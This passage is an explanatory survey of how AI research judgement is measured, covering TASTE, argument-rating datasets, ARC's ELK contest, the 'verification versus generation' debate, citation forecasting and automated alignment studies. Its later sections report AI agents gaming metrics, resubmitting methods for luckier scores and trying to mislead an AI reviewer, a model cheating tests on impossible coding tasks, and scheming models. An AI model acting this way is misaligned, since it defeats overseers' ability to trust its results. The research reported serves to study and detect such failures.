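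Another objection is that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. The researchers whose scores produced the 77% had also discussed the proposals, though not with the labeller. The models therefore did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, but they might not do worse than a researcher working alone. The team replies that all the models it tested reason before they answer, and that a capable model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a simulated conversation.

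This is a good answer for misreadings, which a model can catch by checking its own work. It is less convincing for disagreements about earlier research or about what would succeed, where a partner brings knowledge the first person lacks. A fairer baseline would be how often the researchers' first, solo scores match the gold labels, which the team can calculate from scores it already has. Solo researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time across all the proposals, so this baseline might not be far above Fable 5's 60%.

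Baig and colleagues accept that ten researchers may not represent the field, and that some of them judged proposals outside their speciality. They rely on the confidence filter to reduce the second problem, but the filter left labels from only six of the ten, which makes the sample even less likely to represent the field.

TASTE's filters keep only pairs in which one confident researcher saw a clear winner, while real decisions are often between two proposals that look about equally good. This makes the models' failure more serious, since they struggled with the cases that should be easiest. A model that eventually scores 80% may also still be no help with close calls.

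Using proposals from a single model is easier to defend, because TASTE is meant to test whether models can judge the kind of proposals that an automated research system would produce and have to sift through. But the results may not carry over to human proposals, or to those of a stronger model whose best ideas differ more from its worst.

The team tried to compare AI proposals with human ones, but the result doesn't show whether the two are equally good. Researchers preferred each about half the time, but they also agreed with each other only about half the time, and judges who guess will produce a 50% win rate however different the proposals are. These researchers had neither discussed the proposals nor rated their confidence, and the team concluded that the judges would have needed more time and a discussion to give useful answers.

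In December 2025, the team also entered two proposals from an earlier AI system in a real selection round for the fellowship. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. People had picked these two from a batch of 40, so the better result partly reflects human taste.

### Poor judgement or a different opinion

A model can score badly on TASTE because it judges research badly or because it values different things from the people who supplied the labels. To investigate this, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel, and compared the answers with the models' choices and the gold labels.

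| Correlation of the models' ratings with | Their own choices | The gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models chose the proposals they rated more important, but those ratings had little to do with the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to choose the proposals the models rated more novel (a correlation of 0.4), but novelty had almost no effect on the models' own choices. If the ratings follow a bell curve, always picking the proposal rated more novel would match the gold label about two-thirds of the time, which is better than any model's headline score. Such a rule is easy to find after seeing the answers, but it suggests that the models could detect something the researchers valued and gave it too little weight.

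This looks partly like a difference in values, similar to the differences among the researchers. But the models may also be bad at judging importance. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody knows which of these projects would have made AI safer.

A difference in values is a weaker excuse for a low score on TASTE than it seems, though, because the main test asked models to predict what a researcher had preferred. Someone with unusual taste can still learn what colleagues like. A model that can't predict its users' preferences is a poor substitute for their feedback, even if its own preferences are sound.

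A company that mainly wants good research would need to know which proposals work. Models can do much better when they are graded on results than they do on TASTE. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on how efficiently they chose experiments for a given problem, and the best model beat the best human experts. Choosing experiments is a different skill from choosing the problem, so this result doesn't contradict TASTE.

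The most direct test would be to carry out both proposals in some of the pairs that Fable 5 and the gold labels rank differently, without telling the people doing the work how either ranked them. The fellowship gives each project two people for four months, so even ten pairs with no shared proposals would take 160 person-months, or more than 13 years of work. Someone would still have to judge which project in each pair turned out better.

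## Rating arguments about alignment that no experiment can settle

The proposals in TASTE describe projects that somebody could carry out, but some research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) consists entirely of arguments. For example, one researcher argues that a training method would teach a future AI to deceive its overseers, and another looks for a hole in the argument. Nobody can test the argument by experiment, because the AI doesn't exist yet, and the argument is too informal for a proof checker.

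*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if nobody can look up the answer and there is no agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating it. The paper therefore rates arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers have never settled whether utilitarianism is right, for example, but people on both sides accept that some objections to it are serious.

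### What the raters scored

The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people contributed 512 ratings in total. Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

Raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product measures how far the critique refutes the whole position. If half the position rests on a claim, and the critique half-refutes that claim, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Raters also scored correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to one issue. For the overall score, they started from the product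 and adjusted it up or down for things like insight and errors.

One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from pure facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. This critique received scores between 0.95 and 1.

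### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues compare two raters by taking a weighted average of the gaps between the raters' scores, with half the weight on the overall score. They use the product of centrality and strength because raters often divide it differently between the two. Suppose a critique says that a voting system fails an "extremely important" test, but the test is in fact unimportant. One rater may call this a weak attack on a central claim and another a strong attack on a minor one, even though they agree on how much damage it does.

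The table shows how far three raters and GPT-5, the best model at the time, were from Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques.

| Second rater | Critiques | Rater's average gap | GPT-5's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The people were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, but not by much. In a more careful test, four raters scored the same 52 critiques and two others scored some of them. The group then discussed the results for seven or eight hours. Raters' first scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their final scores were 0.06 to 0.07 away. GPT-5 was 0.17 away. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because each person's final scores are part of the average.

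The rise in agreement needs the same caution as the rise in the NIH panels, because the raters had no comparison group. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument itself, which should help.

Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings in this test before she saw anyone else's. Her average distance from the group's final scores fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so more than a third of the original distance was apparently error she could correct by rechecking. None of the peer review experiments could measure this kind of error, because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

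Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Three of them remained after discussion. One was about a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose legs were removed at birth by their government, and claims that both are equally unfree to walk. Raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. Rating arguments instead of conclusions doesn't help much when the argument is an appeal to intuition.

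### How the models scored

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models rank critiques of the same position in the right order. When a model misorders a pair, its penalty is the difference between the scores Cooper gave the two critiques, so misordering a 0.45 and a 0.43 adds only 0.02. GPT-5's average penalty was 0.080 per pair, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Random guessing gets half of the pairs wrong, so getting every pair wrong would give an average penalty of about 0.35. GPT-5's penalty was about 23% of that maximum.

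Letting models reason for longer before they answered made little difference. The team's best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training doesn't carry over to rating arguments.

Models may also have scored well by recognising a critique's style instead of judging its quality, because the team's own long critiques are almost always strong and model-written ones are disproportionately weak. The human raters could often tell when a model had written a critique, although the software hid the source.

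### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA, had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. It is the largest part of an index that Redwood Research built with Anthropic, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. The index is a weighted average of three scores:

- **LMCA (60%)** compares a model's ratings of arguments with those of the human raters.
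- **ACCoRD (20%)** tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think that A and B together are more probable than A alone.
- **DTBench (20%)** has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict what the model will do, or in which it deals with copies of itself.

The LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average human ratings, multiplied by 100, as Epoch AI explains. Human ratings are noisy, so the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score about 85. The highest realistic score on the index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

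If an ideal judge's ratings correlate at 0.85 with the human ones, real differences between the arguments account for about 0.72 (0.85²) of the variation in the human ratings. Bornmann and colleagues found a much lower average, 0.34, for journal reviewers. But LMCA mixes very poor critiques with excellent ones, which makes agreement easier. Its raters are also mostly close colleagues, so some of the 0.72 may reflect a shared outlook rather than the quality of the arguments.

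A correlation is also unaffected by errors that are the same for every item. If a model rated every argument 0.2 too high, this would not lower its correlation, even though leniency was one of the main faults of AI graders on proofs.

The other two parts have clearer right answers but measure less of what a research group wants. A model can pass the consistency test above by giving any two claims a probability of 50% each. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that part now does little to separate the leading models. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Cooper checked them all. Cooper also rated all but 16 of the LMCA arguments, so 80% of the index depends on work that she rated or checked.

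Most of the LMCA ratings come without an explanation. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a project that uses the dataset, notes that explaining a rating in writing takes experts much more effort than giving one. So an outsider can see that Cooper gave a critique 0.35 but often can't see why.

### A prize decided by counterexamples

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest whose judges had to give a specific kind of reason. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI to report what it knows. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains the problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A robber, or the AI itself, might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter" that tells people what the AI knows about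 the diamond. But a reporter that only predicts what a person watching the video would believe could do equally well in training.

Nobody could test the entries on a real AI of this kind, so Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples that had defeated earlier ideas. These were imaginable situations in which a training method would produce a dishonest reporter. An entry won at least $5,000 if ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it, even if it did not solve the problem. A sufficiently promising new idea could win $50,000. ARC could add counterexamples during the contest, and it warned that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes "at our discretion".

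The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals, gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The awards totalled $274,000, and nobody won $50,000.

ARC used most of its discretion in deciding what counted as a new counterexample. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI. ARC's first objection was that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. It thought this was possible in practically any situation, so the objection required no new assumption about the world. Entries that failed to this objection got only an honourable mention. Others blocked such codes, for example by limiting the possible answers. ARC could defeat these only by supposing that the reporter could hide its code in facts that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the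 far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial new assumption, so these entries won prizes.

Another group of entries penalised the reporter for using too much of the AI's internal state. The counterexample to one version had an "identical structure" to a published counterexample but was not technically the same. ARC said it was "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries deserved a prize. ARC rarely had to decide, because most of them included something else that needed a more complicated counterexample.

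The judges of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and did not plan to correct their mistakes. They warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently reflect an idea's value. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first 30 proposals earned $70,000. If the final total includes this money, those proposals received about $2,300 each on average, and the other 167 about $1,200. Stricter judging may partly explain the difference, but early entrants may also have been better prepared.

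The rule still limited the judges more than a general question about quality would have. To reject an entry, they had to describe a situation in which it fails, and anyone who understood the problem could check the description. The rule was a weaker limit on what they accepted, because an entry could win if the judges failed to notice that an old counterexample defeated it.

### Whether judging ideas is easier than producing them

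ARC's judges found counterexamples to every main family of proposals, although nobody had a solution. This might suggest that alignment ideas are easier to judge than to produce. If that is true in general, AI systems could produce most alignment research while people check it. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed this plan in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022), and the discussion under the post is still one of the clearest on the subject.

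Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to see who is winning a football match than to play well, and easier to compare phones than to build one. His main example from research is the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes over a thousand hours and reviewing it perhaps twelve, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject and on 94% of decisions about talks and spotlights.

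These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have agreed on whether to accept a paper 65% of the time. For talks and spotlights, random choice would have produced about 94% agreement, because each committee left out nearly every paper. Leike says that if reviewers agreed no more often than chance, that should count against his view. In TASTE, experienced safety researchers working alone agreed on only 53% of pairs, but they spent just minutes on each proposal and were not judging finished research.

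John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the usual examples of checking being easier than generating are a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the intuition to NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check. For other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

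A judge can avoid this problem by rejecting every program that isn't obviously fine and asking for another. Leike makes a similar point about alignment, where accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, and more computing power can produce more proposals. But strictness only helps a judge who can tell good proposals from bad ones, and a strict prompt did little to help most of the AI graders that Ho and colleagues tested.

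Wentworth also objects to rewarding an AI for proposals that look good to people. He argues that only a tiny fraction of the ten-page documents that would convince a reviewer are right, because being right is a complicated extra condition. He concludes that training for approval mostly finds proposals that fool the reviewer. Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to humans, but that almost all of their convincing proposals are not wrong in practice. Wentworth answered that people can examine their own thinking as well as the result, and that an AI could more easily fake reasoning that people can follow.

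Christiano's reply about the number of bad proposals seems right, because that number matters only if the author is in effect choosing at random among the convincing ones, and an honest researcher isn't. But an AI rewarded only for approval has no separate reason to prefer the good ones, so Wentworth's worry still applies to that kind of training. Another commenter suggested avoiding the problem by training AI to imitate existing alignment research.

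Christiano also argued that the answer depends on how long the judges have. Fooling them is easier when they have little time, but with a long evaluation and well-informed critics, he expects doing good work to soon become easier. This is probably the strongest reply to the sceptics, and people could test it by planting flaws in proposals and varying how much time reviewers get.

Wei Dai, who has a background in cryptography, doubts that more time is enough. Leike had argued that if nobody can recognise a good proposal, humans who solve alignment won't be able to convince anyone either. Dai thinks the usual danger is that informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily. Formalising these arguments doesn't help much, because people still need an informal argument that the formal concepts match what they care about. Even if people keep looking for flaws, they won't know when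 it is safe to stop and run the system.

Dai pointed to the history of cryptography as a warning. Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher, or an attack on one, is still easier than inventing it. Dai answered that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what makes a cipher good, and that there is still no proof that AES is secure. Both can be right, because Dai is counting the effort of learning to judge ciphers at all, while Christiano is counting the effort of judging one more. People have already done most of the work of learning to judge ciphers, but Leike himself writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work is real progress.

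By the end of the discussion, Leike thought it unlikely that unaided humans would reliably reject all bad proposals. He relied on a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can produce them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and is more optimistic about automating those. That leaves conceptual work as the hard case, since experiments and formal proofs help least there.

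### Errors that reviewers miss and papers share

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine what happens if AIs that are not trying to sabotage anything take over this kind of work. The AIs' final product would be an estimate of the probability that the next AI is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. This estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about behaviour outside the test.

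Reviewers may miss more errors in AI research than in human research, for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Reviewers may also have to rush through much more work, and some arguments may eventually be too difficult for any human to follow.

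Current models do make errors. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. But somebody caught these attempts, so they are not evidence that undetected errors are common. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, and their case is itself a conceptual argument about future systems.

The second half of the argument applies even if every paper is sound. Suppose an AI is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each test it. Each test has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the AI is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. If the tests are independent, ten reassuring results make the AI 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to be safe as to be scheming, so the chance that it is scheming is about 0.1%.

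Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption, in which case the tests are 80% likely to give reassuring results even if the AI is scheming. The risk after ten reassuring results is then about 9%. A thousand more papers with the same assumption would leave the risk at about 9%, because they would all be wrong if the assumption is false.

Human researchers share assumptions, but AI researchers may share more of them because copies of one model have the same training. The links between thousands of papers would also be harder to trace. Using models from several companies would help with errors specific to one model, but not with errors that come from similar training data or from the human reviewers.

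In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a false assurance could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. The disagreement is partly about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which Bowkis and colleagues consider uncertain.

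They see two main ways to train AI for these tasks. One is to train it on related tasks that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over, though somebody still has to check whether it did. The other is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AIs debate until a person only has to settle one point. Some of those points will still be matters of judgement, and existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are linked.

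Most of the proposed experiments need tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. One option is to have non-experts, with AI help, judge work that experts can already grade. Another is to use research finished after a model's training data ends. In one experiment, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would use AI to look for them. This would measure how many planted errors reviewers miss, but only for errors the first team could think of.

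## Scoring research by later results instead of opinion

Planting errors in papers is one way to test reviewers against something other than each other's opinions, and waiting for later results is another. If two experts disagree about which of two ideas is better, somebody can try both, or count how often later papers cite each one. Researchers use these outcomes as proxies for quality in place of expert judgement.

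### Citations and their slopes

Citations are the cheapest outcome to collect, because databases already record them. *TastyBench*, which Parv Mahajan and colleagues published in December 2025, tests whether language models can tell which papers will gain citations fastest. The team found 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by trial and reward, and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for tasks such as mathematics and coding. It fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over the first 15 months,

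citations after t months = a + bt

and ranked the papers by the slope b, which it calls citation velocity. Here are two invented papers, with their total citations so far:

| Months since publication | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 20 | 32 | 41 | 47 | 50 |
| Paper B | 2 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 32 |

To get the slope, multiply each total by its distance from the average month (9), add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances (90). For paper A this gives

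(−6 × 20 − 3 × 32 + 0 × 41 + 3 × 47 + 6 × 50) / 90 = 225 / 90 = 2.5 citations a month

Paper B's slope is also 225/90, so the two papers tie, even though A gained only 3 citations in the last three months and B gained 12. A may have been a passing fashion and B may just be starting to get noticed, but the slope of a straight line doesn't show this difference.

One model summarised each paper's core idea without its results, and another compared the summaries in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at reproducing the ranking, even when prompted directly to pick the paper with the higher citation velocity. No people tried the task, so we don't know whether the models lacked taste or the summaries contained too little information.

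### Field size, fame and fashion

Citation counts also depend on the size of the field. If one paper in twenty cites a useful new method, the method gets 200 citations a year in a field that publishes 4,000 papers and 20 in a field that publishes 400.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore compared only papers from the same field and around the same date. They built about 720,000 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations, and trained models to pick that paper from the titles and abstracts. The table shows the accuracy of their best model (30 billion parameters) before and after training.

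| What the model had to predict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at the ICLR conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. A model got credit for a pair only if it picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score 0%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more consistent answers. The smallest model went from 5% to 62%, and much of that gain probably had little to do with taste.

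Training on citations helps to predict review scores, which is somewhat surprising because Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between the two among accepted NeurIPS papers. The difference may be that the ICLR pairs come from all submissions, which should include many papers that are easy to tell apart.

The authors' fame doesn't seem to explain the results, because the models didn't see names and training still helped when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic. Fashion is harder to rule out. The gains persisted when Tong and colleagues matched some pairs by topic, but a model could still learn which methods and phrases are popular within a topic. They acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias in citations, and that some important papers get few citations at first.

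They then trained a second model to propose ideas that the first model predicted would be highly cited. A panel of three other AI models chose its ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so this last result rests only on the opinions of AI graders.

### Forecasts that the future settles

A model tested on old papers may reproduce outcomes that were in its training data. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by asking about papers from after a cutoff date. They gave AI agents a collection of papers from three language-technology conferences between 2021 and 2024, blocked internet access, and asked which of four papers from the same 2025 conference would have the most citations. They counted the citations in November 2025, so the forecasts covered less than a year.

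The agents could see the authors' names, so a good forecast might rely on fame. The collection also gave the older papers' citation counts as of October 2025, well after the January cutoff for most models. That could have helped the agents see which topics had become popular in the meantime.

Letting agents search the collection raised their accuracy on citations by about 10 percentage points. It helped much less with awards, where they had to say whether a paper had appeared in the conference's secondary "Findings" tier, appeared in its main tier, or won an "outstanding" or "best" paper award. None of the 11 models got more than 34% of the 2025 papers right, compared with 25% for guessing. Some scored close to zero, perhaps because they never gave an answer. In 29% of the runs that Ye and colleagues analysed, the agent ran out of steps before answering.

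Award decisions are also opinions, even though they come later and anyone can look them up. A model that predicts them well has learned what award committees like. Ye and colleagues call their benchmark "semi-verifiable" for a similar reason, since people can check a citation count or an award but not the quality it is meant to indicate.

### Predicting which idea works

Experimental results depend less on what other researchers think. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) used pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The task was to predict, from descriptions without results, which method had done better on more of the benchmarks.

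Their system combined a version of GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool that searched for related papers. It got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right. Models without this training, such as o3, scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. But they too counted an answer as right only if the model gave it with the pair shown in both orders, so these models may be better than guessing. For example, a model that answers consistently on 70% of pairs and gets three-quarters of those right would score only about 52%.

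Authors usually report that their own new method wins, so a model could score well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was similarly accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous AI labs to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to pick them.

They also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs in language processing. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). A gap of seven pairs out of 45 would arise by chance roughly one time in seven, though the paper describes it as a large margin. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set is stronger evidence.

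The experts were right about as often as people who were guessing, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than guessers would. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people flipping coins would each match the majority about 69% of the time.

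Published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed, so Wen and colleagues also tried the system on unpublished projects from Si's execution study. In 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), it correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat a standard method. The result is encouraging, but 33 cases are too few to rule out luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with a large set of results from public leaderboards.

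### How much computing a good researcher saves

Researchers usually run an experiment, learn from it and then choose the next one. TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, measures how well people and models do this.

The person or model being tested describes experiments in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back, so programming skill makes little difference. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI models. The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one they didn't use. In it, the researcher chooses a tenth of a large, messy collection of web pages in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts high-quality text as well as possible.

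At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. If the best expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours and a model reaches 1.0 after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied so much between tasks.

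A multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the final results were 2.3 times as good. Suppose the expert's score is 0.95 after 20 hours and rises to 1.0 over the next 20. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, half the time the expert took, and gets a multiplier of 2. This may help explain why the multiplier of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert have doubled only about every 15 months.

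The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because it sets their average over six attempts against the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. But the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, which many researchers would now do.

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The models also didn't win through great originality. An AI grader classified 540 of their submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature, and it found none among the experts' submissions either.

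### Automated researchers on ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the same principle to AI safety. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's code.

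The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model starts at 0.4 out of 1 and training raises it to 0.7, that closes 0.3/0.6 = 50% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is lower for uneven progress with the same average. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%, while closing 50% of both gives 50%. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

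The best methods closed between 26% of the gap for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people measure success. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But on three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities.

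The researchers also got one try each and couldn't adjust their approach after seeing a score. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it. If chance moves each score by about 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will look about 8 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and AI.

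A fairer test of the researchers' taste is whether their ideas helped the agents get better results. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well.

### Good results without good agreement

On Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, by contrast, the best model matched safety researchers' preferences only 60% of the time. One reason for the difference is that models in TASTE judge projects nobody has started, while the agents in the last two studies could learn from their mistakes. If only one in fifty of an agent's methods beat the best human idea, 150 attempts would produce at least one such method 95% of the time. Taste matters less when attempts take few resources and the score is reliable, and much more for a four-month fellowship project, because nobody can try 150 of those.

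Models may also score poorly against expert opinion because the experts are wrong. If experts do no better than chance at predicting which method will win, as in Wen's comparison, a model with good judgement will often disagree with them. But this can't explain low scores on TASTE, where models mainly had to predict the researchers' choices.

The most important difference is that someone had already defined success. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this helps by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with had been able to see the scores. Still, one would expect a drop if part of a researcher's skill is working out what to measure.

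TasteVal doesn't test an even earlier step, choosing the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Scoring research by later results moves the resolver's discretion from grading the work to choosing the measure. Chen and colleagues could skip human grading of each method because they had already accepted certain benchmarks as measures of deception or sycophancy. Someone still has to judge whether those benchmarks capture what people fear from a deceptive AI.

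### Delays and ideas that nobody tries

Some outcomes, such as five-year citation counts, arrive so late that few people will still be using the model that made the forecast. Testing on older papers avoids the wait, but the model may remember what happened to them. Ye and colleagues compared award predictions for papers from before and after the cutoff, with conflicting results. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 47% to 30% on the later papers, as expected if it remembered some of the earlier awards, but GPT-5.2 rose from 4% to 29%.

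Outcomes are also missing for every idea that nobody tries. Suppose a funder's AI judge approves 20 of 100 proposals, and 10 of those succeed. If 40 of the 80 rejected proposals would have succeeded too, the judge did no better than a lottery, but the funder can't tell because those proposals were never funded. Funding a few rejected proposals at random would give an estimate of how many would have succeeded, though it would mean backing some projects that the judge rated likely to fail.

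### Gaming the measure

A measure that works for judging research may stop working once people or AI systems try to score well on it. Citation counts are vulnerable to this because AI increasingly helps to write papers. Ye and colleagues mention research suggesting that language models reproduce existing citation patterns and sometimes amplify them. If AI systems choose ideas that they predict will be cited, and similar systems then decide what to cite, high citation counts will increasingly reflect the tendencies of those systems.

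Experimental scores are harder to inflate, but agents in Chen's study still tried to, and monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. None of these became a reported result, though monitoring may have missed some cheating. Using several benchmarks also helped, because methods that agents developed against only one didn't generalise.

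People can miss this kind of cheating even when they know the task well. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a fairly successful research run that AI agents carried out at Arcadia Impact. The researcher in charge did not notice that one agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric, and the team discovered this only when it analysed the logs.
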